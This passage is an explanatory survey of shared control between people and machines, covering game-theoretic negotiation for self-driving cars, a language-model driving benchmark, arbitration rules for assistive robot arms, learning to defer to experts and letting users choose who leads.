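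Their own model is a leader–follower game in which the car and the driver influence each other move by move. Every half second for five seconds, the car chooses an action and the driver then chooses a response. The car works backwards from the end, as in Sequential Chicken, so it takes account of how it will react to what the driver does. To keep the calculation manageable, this five-second game uses only a rough description of the two cars' positions and relative speed. A second planner, with a realistic model of how the car handles, works out the next half second in detail and uses the five-second game to evaluate each resulting position.

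The long game models the human as noisily rational, meaning that the person usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. The odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the power of β times the difference in their values. If moving over is better for the driver by 2 units, the driver moves over 88% of the time when β is 1 and 65% of the time when β is 0.3. A low β therefore represents low confidence in the car's model of people.

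Fisac and colleagues compared planners in three situations on a simulated two-lane highway. The robot car's objective favored being in the left lane, driving slightly faster than the human and being in front. In the easy merge, the robot car started ahead of the human in the right lane. A planner with a horizon of only half a second moved over slowly, while those that used a long-horizon game moved over quickly. In the hard merge, the robot car started behind the human. The short-horizon planner passed the human but never moved into the left lane, while the others did both.

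In the overtaking test, the robot car started behind the human in the same lane. With the short-sighted planner, it sped up, then braked and stayed behind. In a version of the long game where the human always keeps to the left lane, the car pulled out to the right, reached almost 144 kilometres an hour, and moved back in front of the human. In a fuller version, where the human can also change lanes, the car first drove up close behind to press the driver to move over, and went round only if the driver stayed in the lane.

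The researchers also put the term for the human's response back into the detailed planner, so that the car again assumed the driver would adapt to its immediate plans. In the hard merge, the car cut into the left lane before it had passed the human, and they collided. Overestimating the driver's response could also make the car too cautious. A planner that looked two seconds ahead on the same assumption kept predicting that a driver holding a steady 24 metres per second would speed up, so the car braked abruptly and stayed behind.

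The drivers in all these tests were simulated, using an optimiser much like the one that steered the robot car. The results show that a car can exploit reactions it models well, but not how often real drivers would react that way.

### Edging forward to find out

A driver who pulls up close behind another car to see whether it will move over is probing, or acting partly to gather information. Careful drivers do it too. At a junction where the view is blocked or the driver opposite is undecided, they creep forward a little and watch what happens. The movement shows that they want to go, and the other driver's response helps them judge whether they can.

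Suppose a car thinks there is a 50% chance that the other driver will yield, and it edges forward. In response, 90% of drivers who mean to yield brake, and 10% of those who mean to go brake briefly. If the other car brakes, the chance that its driver is yielding rises to 90%. That is still far below the 99.96% the car needed in the earlier calculation, which weighed a 4-second delay against a collision counted as 10,000 seconds of delay. Reaching that level would take four such signals in a row, all independent. Waiting until the other car has stopped is usually quicker and more reliable.

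Probing brings the car closer to the conflict, so a sensible design would allow it only while the car can still yield. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety offers one way to set that limit. With the response time and braking rate used earlier, a car creeping at 1 metre per second can stop within 1.25 metres, so it can edge forward until it is that far from the other car's path and still yield, however the other driver responds. A faster car would have to stay much further back, where the other driver is less likely to notice a small change of speed.

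*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026), a test for language models, rewards this kind of patience. It puts a model in control of a simulated car and describes the traffic in words. Every half second of simulated time, the model chooses whether to proceed, yield or stop and how hard to accelerate. It is never told what the other road user intends and has to work this out from their movements.

The model drives in three situations. In a standoff at a T-junction, the other car will either drive through or brake to let the model go. In the pedestrian test, someone either crosses the road or lurches towards it and stops short. In the merge, a car in the next lane may or may not make room. The right action depends on the other driver's or pedestrian's hidden intention, so the model will crash in some episodes if it always goes and never arrive if it always stops.

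In June 2026, Kumar tested six models, all older or smaller than the leading models of the time. The table shows the share of 200 episodes in which each got through safely. It also includes a program that always goes and a scripted expert that creeps forward until the other side shows what it will do.

| | Standoff | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
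| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Always go | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Scripted expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The expert's perfect score in the standoff is doubtful, since Kumar also reports a score of 0.89 for it there. If 0.89 is correct, the three best models beat the expert. In the merge, all six models did worse than a program that simply goes.

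DeepSeek's cautious style suited the standoff, where its score was nearly perfect, but not the encounters with pedestrians, where it ran out of time in 65% of episodes. In those episodes it inched forward to test how the pedestrians would respond, but it didn't act on their response and never cleared the crossing. In the standoff, Mistral's model chose the right manoeuvre for the other car's intention 92% of the time but got through in only 58% of episodes.

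In the hardest version of the standoff, the other car brakes as if to yield, then drives on as soon as the model acts on that signal. Qwen's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek's from 0.90 to 0.60. Gemini's stayed close to 1.00, apparently because it waited for a firmer sign. These tests are small and artificial, with two road users and no cameras, and stronger models might well do better, but they do distinguish between reading someone's intention and acting on it in time.

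### Wrong models, threats and bullying

All these methods depend on a model of how people behave, and the model may be wrong. Camara and colleagues tried to measure what people want by having eight pairs play Sequential Chicken as a board game. Both players started ten squares from the crossing, secretly chose cards marked 1 or 2, and revealed them together. Each pair played three games as if commuting to work. In three more, the first across won two chocolates and the second won one, but a collision left both with nothing. The players acted as if saving time mattered more than avoiding a crash, especially when playing for chocolate. Those preferences would be a poor basis for programming a car, and the researchers suspect that the board made people think about winning.

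Supporters of negotiation can reply that a machine need not trust its model blindly. Trautman's robot stops relying on cooperation when a person shows no sign of it. In Fisac and colleagues' overtaking test, the car passed the human when β was 1 but stayed behind when it was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver made a collision more likely. Engineers could also combine negotiation with fixed rules, as in Hasuo's scheme, and have a simpler controller brake whenever the negotiating one is about to take the car out of the safe region. This protects people from a bad model, but if they know the car will always brake in the end, it loses much of its power to make them yield.

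That loss matters because negotiation in Sequential Chicken depends on the threat of a collision. Human drivers can pose this threat without meaning to, because pedestrians know that any driver might be distracted or slow to react. A manufacturer would have to build the threat into its cars, and it could hardly tell a regulator that they will, by design, hit a pedestrian once in every million such encounters. It also could not promise perfect safety in public and rely on people to doubt the promise. At a marked crosswalk, the law already determines who should yield, which leaves less to negotiate.

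The game theorists propose replacing the crash with a milder penalty. Camara and colleagues suggest sounding a horn at pedestrians or spraying them with water. Soni and Fox point to the discomfort people feel when a vehicle comes too close. Such a penalty can be real without injuring anyone, but the vehicle has to impose it more often. In the simplified game, if failing to settle who goes first is as bad as losing 10 seconds instead of 100, the two sides suffer the penalty in about one encounter in nine. A street where vehicles regularly crowd or soak people might be efficient, but few pedestrians would welcome it. Fox and colleagues also suggest that other signals of intent could lower the risk of collision, which seems a better place to start.

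Negotiation also risks favouring whoever is harder to hurt. Camara and Fox report that when a crash is worse for the pedestrian than for the vehicle, the best strategies make the pedestrian yield more often. Soni and Fox describe this shift as the vehicle yielding less. The vehicle goes first more often because it can do more damage, which is the reverse of the Highway Code's principle.

This result depends on how the model picks an equilibrium. In the random equilibrium of the single round of Chicken, each side's chance of going depends only on what the other side stands to lose. If a crash meant a loss of 1,000 seconds for the pedestrian and 10 for the car, the car would go 0.2% of the time and the pedestrian 20%. A designer who wants to protect pedestrians can't rely on game theory alone, because different equilibria can give opposite answers.

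Fisac and colleagues reply that a car that predicts people's reactions need not be aggressive, since its behaviour depends on the goals its designers set. The designers could, for instance, penalise it for making other drivers brake sharply. In the team's own tests, the car tailgated because its goal was to be in front and a driver was in its way. Companies already make such choices, as Waymo did when it gave its robotaxis a more assertive driving style.

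One fair goal would be to count everyone's delay equally. If a car with one passenger and a lone pedestrian would each lose two seconds by waiting, the total delay is the same whoever goes first, and the greater harm to the pedestrian in a crash is a reason for the car to yield. A delivery vehicle with no passengers should yield unless its cargo is urgent. A minibus carrying twenty commuters has a much stronger claim to go first, particularly over someone who steps in front of it for fun.

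## The view that control should go to the more reliable side

When a person and a program share a robot arm, only the person has a goal, unlike at a crossing, where a car and a pedestrian each have somewhere to go. The program is there to help the person reach that goal, so supporters of the third view give control of each part of the job to whichever side is more likely to get it right.

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried this with a task that neither side could do well alone. A pilot had 30 seconds to land a small drone on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The pilot could see the room only through that camera. The program had the drone's exact position from a motion-capture system, but no information about which object to face. The pilot controlled the drone while pressing a key, and the program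 flew it the rest of the time.

Four people made 20 attempts to fly a drone to a pad alone and 20 with a program's help. They rarely reached the pad alone. With help, they turned the drone towards the object, let the program fly to the pad, and succeeded far more often. Four pilots are too few to measure the benefit, but it clearly arose because only the pilot knew where to point the camera and the program was better at flying.

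Assistive arms have a similar imbalance, because an arm may have seven joints while its user has one joystick. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave 18 volunteers a single joystick, which they had to switch between moving the gripper horizontally and raising or lowering it. On a task that involved moving two objects onto pedestals, the volunteers finished faster and used the joystick much less when helped by a program that located the objects by camera. A wheelchair user who steers by sipping and puffing on a tube has even fewer commands. They can easily choose a doorway, but driving through it takes many small corrections, which a program with distance sensors can make continuously.

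### Blending two commands

Roboticists use the word arbitration for the rule that decides how much of each side's command the machine carries out. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that several existing rules are versions of one method, policy blending. The program infers the person's goal, estimates how confident it can be, and mixes the two commands:

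command carried out = w × program's command + (1 − w) × person's command

The blending weight, w, is 0 when the person has full control and 1 when the program does.

Many programs infer the goal by treating the user as noisily rational. Suppose one cup is on the left and another is on the right, and people who want the left cup are three times as likely to push left as people who want the right one. If both cups are equally likely at first, one push to the left makes the left cup 75% likely and a second makes it 90% likely. Each further push to the left triples the odds of the left cup.

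The confidence that sets the weight can be simpler than this. In their experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa used

c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance from the user's reach to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10.

Blending can move the arm opposite to the user's push when the program infers the wrong goal. For example, a person may push fully left while the program wrongly infers that they want the cup on the right and pushes fully right. If a full push left is +1 and a full push right is −1, giving the program's command a weight of 0.4 produces 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = +0.2, so the arm moves slowly left. A weight of 0.8 produces −0.6, so the arm moves right.

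The arm changes direction at a weight of 0.5 if the person can push fully, but at one third if they can push only half as hard. People with weak input have the most to gain from help but are the least able to correct it.

Belsare and colleagues cap the weight at 0.8, because earlier studies found that users like to keep some control and to correct the robot. As the example shows, the cap alone does not let the person win. It works together with a measure of confidence that takes account of the person's objections:

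c = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement is 1 when the person pushes straight towards the predicted object and −1 when they push directly away from it. With the gripper almost at the object, confidence is 1 if the person pushes towards it and 0.4 if they push away. Lower confidence gives the program less weight, so a person who keeps pushing away gets more control. If they are happy to let the program lead, they can release the stick.

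### Timid and aggressive help

Designers also have to choose how fast the weight should rise. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid program with an aggressive one. The timid program's weight rose with its confidence but levelled off before the program had full control. The aggressive program took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

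*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) describes a study in which eight students controlled a robot called HERB by moving their own arms, and had to grasp the farther of two objects. The researchers controlled whether the robot was right about the goal. In half the tasks they gave it the goal. In the others it predicted whichever object was closest, so it was wrong until the student had steered nearer to the correct one.

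Tasks took 30 seconds longer on average when the prediction was wrong, and 19 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help. But when the reach was difficult and the prediction was correct, every student was faster with aggressive help.

Aggressive help did worse on average partly because the researchers made the robot wrong half the time. If taking over saves 10 seconds when the program is right and adds 40 when it is wrong, it saves time on average only if the program is right more than 80% of the time. An aggressive program therefore needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability, and distance to the predicted object is a crude one. In Belsare and colleagues' formula, confidence rises as the gripper approaches that object, even if the program itself is moving the gripper there.

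A program can also be sure which object the person wants and still be bad at reaching it. Li, Bowman and Zhang point out in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control with Multi-Source Uncertainty* (2020) that researchers have followed contradictory rules. Many give the program more control near the object because the goal is clearer by then, while others give it less because small errors in the camera or motors matter most at the end.

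Li and colleagues set the program's weight by multiplying its confidence about the goal by its confidence in its own aim. Halfway to the object, these might be 0.8 and 0.9, for a weight of 0.72. Close to the object, they might be 0.98 and 0.3, which lowers the weight to 0.29. The person starts the movement, the program does much of the middle, and the person finishes.

Ten people tested the three rules in 370 trials by steering a robot's screwdriver towards bolts. Li and colleagues made the program head for the wrong bolt for 5 or 10 seconds, and misplaced its target by 1 or 3 centimetres. The rule that gave the program more control near the bolt had success rates as low as 37%. The opposite rule's success rates came within about 6 percentage points of the combined rule's, but it was slower. The researchers chose the errors, and participants did not have to control depth, so the exact figures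 may not carry over to real work. Even so, it may be a mistake to let a program finish the job because it assigns a 98% probability to the goal.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending by confidence gives little help until the program can predict one goal with confidence, which may take most of the movement on a crowded table. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that helps with all the possible goals at once. For each action, it estimates how much work would remain to reach each goal, weights those estimates by how likely each goal is, and picks the action with the lowest total.

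Suppose the two cups are some way ahead, one to the left and one to the right. A one-centimetre step straight ahead brings the hand 0.8 centimetres closer to both. A step directly towards one cup brings it 1 centimetre closer to that cup but only 0.3 centimetres closer to the other. If the cups are equally likely, stepping ahead gains 0.8 centimetres on average and stepping towards either cup gains 0.65. The program should therefore move straight ahead and turn towards a cup only when that cup is more than about 71% likely.

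The full calculation is too hard to do exactly because it must cover everything the program might learn later. Javdani and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the program will learn the goal at the next step. The program therefore never moves just to learn what the person wants. It also penalizes any departure from the person's command. It infers the goal only from the person's commands, so that its own movements don't make it more confident.

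Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with this program than with blending, and used the joysticks less. One user never pushed in a direction that led towards all three objects, because the arm moved that way by itself.

The method needs a complete list of goals. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, worked out what a user can make such a program do when there are no obstacles. If the listed goals are three cups that form a triangle, a robot hand that starts outside the triangle moves towards it whatever the user does, and cannot leave once inside, so the user can't make it reach a napkin beyond the edge. The version they analysed leaves out the penalty for departing from the user's command, so a real arm would probably restrict the user less. But users would still steer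 mostly by changing the program's estimate of their goal, which Aronson and Short compare to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control.

They also found that the program's confidence grows without limit. In the earlier example, ten pushes to the left make the odds for the left cup 59,049 to 1. If the user then changes their mind, the program needs eleven pushes to the right before it favours the other cup. Aronson and Short suggest letting old evidence fade. If the program multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 0.8 before adding each new push, ten pushes give odds of only about 135 to 1, and three pushes the other way reverse them.

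### Learning how to divide control

Reddy and colleagues' program uses reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning from rewards which ones lead to good results. It needs no list of goals or model of the user. It receives the user's command along with its sensor readings and learns to estimate the value of each action. Part of the reward is the same for every user, such as a penalty for tilting too far, and the rest depends on whether the user achieved what they wanted.

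The program keeps the person's action unless its estimated value is too low. It scores each action by how much its estimated value exceeds that of the worst action. With a tolerance of 0.6, it rules out any action that scores less than 40% of the best score, then chooses the remaining action most similar to the person's. If the best action scores 10 and the person's scores 5, the program carries out the person's action. If the person's scores 3, the program might keep the steering command but also fire the engine.

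The researchers tested this in *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft at a marked site. The program could not see the site and had to infer its position from the player's commands. It landed there in less than 3% of attempts when working alone. A simulated pilot with slow reactions succeeded in 15% of attempts alone and 29% with the program's help, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. Twelve people then played a version with sturdier landing legs, for 30 rounds alone and 30 with help. All of them succeeded more often and crashed less with help.

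This kind of help may not transfer between people. Another simulated pilot only steered towards the site and never used the main engine. It succeeded in 46% of attempts with help from a program trained with it, but in none with help from a program trained with the slow pilot. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) describes a program that learns to make the smallest change to the person's action that satisfies a set of constraints, which are the same whatever the goal. The program doesn't have to guess what the person wants, and it also works with controls that vary smoothly rather than offering a fixed set of actions.

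Averaging two good commands sometimes produces a bad one. If a person steers a robot arm left around an obstacle and the program steers it right, giving the commands equal weight sends the arm straight into the obstacle. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained a program to yield to the person at such points. The program has a sub-policy for each possible goal that recommends a direction, and it combines these recommendations, giving more influence to likelier goals. If the recommendations point in clearly different directions, training rewards the program for following the person. If they mostly agree, training rewards it for following the sub-policy for the person's true goal, which the program learns once the attempt is over.

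The table shows how many of 15 attempts succeeded with each kind of simulated user and, in brackets, how many included a collision. The middle column is for a program trained only to reach the goal and avoid collisions.

| Simulated user | Trained to yield at disagreements | Trained without this | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the goal | 13 (2) | 10 (9) | 11 (7) |
| Misjudges where the goal is | 8 (0) | 6 (1) | 3 (0) |
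| Slightly erratic | 14 (0) | 12 (2) | 14 (1) |
| Very erratic | 14 (0) | 12 (2) | 14 (0) |

Fifteen attempts is a small sample, and no real people took part. The program trained without the extra reward did worse than no help for three of the four users, so the choice of reward matters. Oh and colleagues' rule also accounts for differences in knowledge. At a fork, the program can calculate both routes, but only the person knows which one they want.

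### Learning to defer

The same view applies to programs that make decisions. A program that reads X-rays cannot average its diagnosis with a radiologist's, so it must either answer or hand over the case. The simplest rule, handing over whenever the program's confidence is low, doesn't account for how well the radiologist would do. In a method called learning to defer, engineers train the program on cases with both the correct answer and the expert's, so that it also learns when the expert is likely to be right.

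Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of image:

| Image | Program correct | Radiologist correct |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 95% | 90% |
| Unusual | 70% | 85% |
| Blurred | 60% | 50% |

The program and the radiologist would each be right 75% of the time alone. If the program handed over every case where its confidence was below 80%, the radiologist would get the unusual and blurred images, and overall accuracy would be about 77%. If it handed over only the unusual images, accuracy would be 80%.

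One way to train such a program is to add "defer" to its list of possible answers. For each training case, the program gets credit for the probability it gives to the correct answer. If the expert was right, it also gets credit for the probability it gives to deferring. With enough data, it learns to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than its own best answer. Engineers can also reduce the credit for deferring to account for the expert's time.

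The training data describe particular experts at a particular time. A newly qualified or tired radiologist might do worse on unusual images than the one in the data. The program's deferrals also change the expert's work. A radiologist who sees only unusual images may get better at them with practice, or may become less familiar with what a typical image looks like. The figure of 85% could then be too high or too low, and checking it would require new data.

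### When the program is confidently wrong

Belsare and colleagues tested what happens when the object a person wants is missing from the program's list of targets. Their 18 volunteers had to reach between two objects and grasp a third behind them. A conventional blending program had only the two front objects on its list, so it kept steering the arm towards one or the other.

People did the task faster and with less effort when they had no help. On a seven-point scale, they rated their frustration at 5.3 with the conventional program and 1.6 with no help. One volunteer thought the robot was stuck in "an infinite loop". Belsare and colleagues say the cap of 0.8 let users eventually override the program. People were much faster with the version that used a camera to look for objects than with the conventional program, and they rated their frustration at only 2.1. The researchers designed this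 task to be easy by hand and hard for the conventional program, so the results show how bad such a failure can be, but not how often it would happen in a kitchen.

Goal inference is prone to this mistake because the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to 100%. If the right goal is not on the list, the program divides all the probability among the wrong ones, and can assign 99% to the better of two bad explanations. In Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), the robot checks whether any listed goal explains the person's input well enough. If none does, it gives back control, watches the person do the task, and adds the new goal to its list.

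Brain–computer interfaces turn brain signals into commands. Farhadi and colleagues describe these signals as noisy and low in information, with large differences between people and even within one person. Noisy commands are a reason to give the program more control, but they also make the person's goal harder to infer. In the earlier example, two pushes were enough to make the program 90% sure of the goal. If people who wanted the left cup were only 1.2 times as likely to produce a "left" signal as people who wanted the other cup, the program would need about 12 signals to be that sure.

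One remedy is to combine several signals. Farhadi and colleagues list a system for stroke rehabilitation in which brain activity triggers the help, and a robotic exoskeleton then blends muscle signals with its own assistance. They also recommend that such systems keep adapting to each user, which could correct a poor estimate of how reliable that user's signals are. However, the program still has to detect when it has helped with the wrong thing.

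### Faster but less satisfying

Even when help works, some people don't want it. Javdani and colleagues asked their ten participants which program they preferred, on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the faster program. The average was 2.9, closer to blending, although participants recognised that they had worked more quickly with the faster program. One complained that the faster program seemed to have a mind of its own. The preference for blending was not statistically significant, and it might not have lasted, since another participant began to like the faster program after more practice.

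In Belsare and colleagues' study, three of the 18 volunteers preferred no help in every task, including one in which a program had the locations of all the objects. They rated their trust at 6 out of 7 when steering alone and about 4 with either program. The volunteers came from a university campus and averaged 25 years old, so people who depend on a robotic arm every day might answer differently. But Dragan and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others in which users also preferred manual control, though they found it more mentally demanding. According to Javdani and colleagues, manual control was no slower in that kind of study, so those users did not give up speed to stay in control.

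In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, students generally preferred the help that let them finish faster, with a correlation of 0.66 between preference and time. On easy tasks, though, some preferred timid help even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others stopped trusting the aggressive program after seeing it make a mistake. They could not tell from its movements whether it was right the next time, and so even a program that is usually right can need constant watching.

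Supporters of this view can reply that a good program should include a penalty for dissatisfaction. Javdani and colleagues' program already has a penalty for departing from the person's command, and its designers could raise it for users who dislike being overruled. The right penalty depends on how much each user values control compared with speed. A program could try to infer this from how often someone resists its help, or the user could set it. Success rates alone can't determine how much a program should help, because people sometimes have good reasons to want less help than would get the job done fastest. Someone recovering from a stroke, for example, may want to lift a cup with their own arm, even slowly and badly, for the exercise.

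## The view that the person should choose who leads

The fourth view is that designers should build machines that let the person choose who leads, instead of leaving a program to work it out. A stroke patient who wants to lift a cup with her own arm, for example, can say so or turn the help down. Supporters think that being in control matters to people in itself, even when it takes them more time or effort. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni cite an experiment on robots that feed people with limited mobility. Participants tended to prefer the methods that took more effort but gave them more control.

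People also want different amounts of help, and the same person may want more when tired. Supporters add that people understand a role more easily when they set it themselves, or can feel it through a handle, than when a program infers it. A control that let them set or feel the role might have helped the students who stopped trusting Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive program.

### From ten levels to a dial

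In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studying remote-controlled undersea machines, listed ten levels of automation. At the first level, the person makes all the decisions and the computer only carries them out. At the fifth, the computer picks an action and waits for approval. At the sixth, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at the tenth it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The list does not specify who picks the level. Designers have usually picked it, although the approval settings on coding agents now let users do so.

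Computer scientists argued about this in the late 1990s, as Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024) recount in *Human Leading or Following Preferences*. Ben Shneiderman wanted people to control software directly, so that it would be predictable and they would remain responsible for the results. Pattie Maes preferred software agents that learned a user's habits and acted on their own initiative.

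In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), people adjusted how much a robot arm helped them by asking for "more", "less" or "a little more". An operator then changed three numbers: the confidence at which the program started to help, the confidence at which its help peaked, and its maximum blending weight. If these are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, the program's weight is 0.3 when its confidence is 0.5. Suppose a request for more help changes the numbers to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The weight at the same confidence then rises to about 0.53. If the person next asked for less, the operator halved the size of the change to keep the setting from swinging back and forth.

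The arm that Collier and colleagues used was simpler to adjust. The user could turn a dial at any time to set the blending weight directly, anywhere from 0 to 1. The arm moved only while the user worked the joystick, so even at a weight of 1 they could stop it by letting go. The researchers gave the program the object's position, so it never headed for the wrong one.

Before the main test, in which the 24 participants used the dial, they grasped a small can several times at weight settings that the researchers chose and did not reveal. They then rated their sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions were causing what happened. One statement they rated was that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will. As the weight setting rose, the ratings fell and the arm took a shorter path to the can.

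Sense of agency and path length were correlated at 0.52, which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between feeling in control and performing well. Raising the program's weight would produce this pattern even if feeling in control did not make people steer badly, because the program both straightens the path and overrides the person. On some attempts with a high weight, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person still rated their agency above the neutral point.

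One explanation is that people compare the movement they expect with the one they get. Collier and colleagues therefore measured the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. If someone pushes left while the program pushes straight ahead with equal force, a program weight of 0.25 turns the arm about 18 degrees from the user's command, and a weight of 0.5 turns it 45 degrees. If both push the same way, the angle is zero at any weight. Larger angles went with lower ratings, so a program might preserve the sense of agency by reducing its weight only when the two commands diverge.

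In the main test, participants used the dial while grasping a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. In 54% of the 192 attempts, the average weight was at or near 0.5. In 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0. Few people wanted to work without help, even though the researchers had told them speed did not matter.

The preference for 0.5 is less informative than it looks, because the dial started there every time. In two-thirds of attempts, people did not turn the dial after the attempt began, perhaps because they were busy with the joystick. Fewer than one attempt in six included a change large enough for people to notice, about 0.2. A designer who provides a dial therefore still strongly influences who leads by choosing where it starts. The study also did not measure whether people feel more in control when they choose the weight themselves than when somebody else chooses the same weight,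 which is what supporters of this view most need to know.

### Leading by force

Someone carrying a load with a robot may have no hand free to turn a dial. The robot can instead judge from the force on the load whether the person wants to lead. Li, Tee and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous role adaptation for human-robot shared control*, designed a robot that does this. It takes the lead and finishes the task if the person applies no force, follows if the person keeps pushing hard, and shares control in between.

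The researchers derived their rule from game theory, but a simplified version shows how such a robot behaves. Let F be the force the person applies and F₀ the force at which the robot should give up the lead entirely. The robot aims for a blending weight of

max(0, 1 − F/F₀),

and every tenth of a second it moves its actual weight a tenth of the way there. Suppose F₀ is 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, and the robot is leading with a weight of 1. If the person stumbles and pushes at 20 newtons for a fifth of a second, the weight falls only to 0.81. If they push that hard for two seconds, it falls to 0.12. A steady push of 5 newtons brings it to 0.75, so the robot still mostly leads but the person can nudge it.

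The team's research agency in Singapore reported in *Continuous adaptation makes for more natural interactions between robots and humans* (2015) that the robot did better in a range of tasks than robots with fixed roles. The researchers had in mind jobs such as welding and polishing, where the robot's role may have to change often.

Force is an ambiguous signal, though. People may push hard because the table is slipping, and someone with weak arms may want to lead but never reach 20 newtons. A designer can lower F₀ for that person, but then the robot will also give way to accidental bumps.

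A robot that exerts more force does not suit everyone either. In *Increased Complexity of a Human-Robot Collaborative Task May Increase the Need* (Kropivšek Leskovar and Petrič, 2022), four people held a robot arm and steered a dot around an obstacle to a target. The researchers multiplied the robot's force by 0.75 to make it follow, 1 to make it an equal and 1.25 to make it lead. People were faster with the robot than alone, whatever its role. But they never hit the obstacle when working alone, and with the robot they hit it in 9 of 180 attempts when it followed, 12 when it was an equal and 15 when it led. Two of them found the task more of a strain with the robot, while the other two found it easier the more influence the robot had.

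Pairs of people also work out who leads by feel. In *Leader-Follower Dynamics in Complex Obstacle Avoidance Task* (Kropivšek Leskovar, Čamernik and Petrič, 2022), 16 people moved a dot to a target, first alone and then in pairs whose combined force moved a single dot. Only one member of each pair could see an obstacle in the way. The partners swapped roles during the movement, but the one who had performed better alone led overall, even when only the other could see the obstacle.

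People who choose by feel might choose well if the better performer naturally takes the lead. But the better performer here was the person who reached a higher top speed when working alone, and leading meant pushing harder, so the result may show only that people who move vigorously alone also do so with a partner. The partner who could see the obstacle had more useful information, which a robot that yields to whoever pushes hardest could not detect.

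### A robot on a leash

Guide dogs and their owners use a handle or a lead to work out who should decide what. In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021) imitated this with 18 students and a large, heavy robot on a leash. Each student and the robot had to cross a field together. They started with 60 points, lost one every second, and gained 10 for each hidden virtual object they collected. The robot had the objects' locations, but only the student could judge the route and the distance left.

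An experimenter on the field steered the robot by set rules. The robot came towards the student if they pulled the leash tight, and generally went for the nearest object if they let it hang loose. The students had a reason to switch between the two, because they would miss objects if they always pulled and waste time if they never did. Some reconsidered who should lead when they heard the sound for collecting an object, when the robot pulled or stopped, or as they got near the end.

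Over four rounds, six students mostly led the robot with the leash, and another six led at first but followed more in later rounds. The students who learned to follow tended to score higher. Van Zoelen and colleagues caution that the groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the difference makes sense, since those students were using the robot's abilities.

Students rated the teamwork as smoother with each round, whatever their style. Those who led more rated it somewhat lower, a result that also appears in *Adaptive Leader-Follower Behavior in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020). Leading may have made the robot seem uncooperative, or students who already found it uncooperative may have pulled harder.

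Someone who chooses to follow still needs a leader that notices when they fall behind. *LeadVLA* (2026) describes a robot that leads a person along a given route and learns when to adjust its pace and path to suit them. The robot succeeded more often with this program than with the others tested, but it still performed far worse than humans, especially when several people were around and it was unclear whom the robot was leading.

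### Adapting to what the person prefers

A robot can also work out from someone's decisions whether they like to lead. The robot in *Adapting to Human Preferences to Lead or Follow in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, 2023) leads by default, but lets the person lead if they seem to want to and are doing well. It takes the lead back if their performance becomes poor. The researchers adopted this compromise between choice and reliability because, in an earlier study with a simulated robot, balancing the person's wishes against the team's goals had kept performance high without making people think worse of the robot.

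They later tested the robot with 48 people, mostly students. Each person had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of coloured blocks, then got a sheet that showed two possible colours for some places. The person and the robot fetched blocks to rebuild the pattern, and each could assign blocks to the other through a tablet. The robot also removed blocks the person had put in the wrong place.

In interviews afterwards, 37 of the 48 participants said they preferred to lead, 20 of them only slightly. Seven preferred to follow, and four fitted neither description. The robot's slowness probably contributed to the preference for leading, since people who could fetch blocks faster than the robot had a reason to do the work themselves. One participant said of the robot, "Mentally, it can compensate for me, but physically, I can compensate for it".

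On the hardest pattern, people chose fewer blocks for themselves and did more of what the robot assigned. Some had decided to follow, but the robot had also taken the lead back from people who made mistakes. The researchers had deliberately made it awkward to refuse an assignment. A person had to mark the block as placed and then as returned, so some may have accepted just to avoid the extra steps.

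People who described themselves as authoritarian leaders accepted more assignments from the robot. How someone likes to lead other people may therefore be a poor guide to what they want from a machine.

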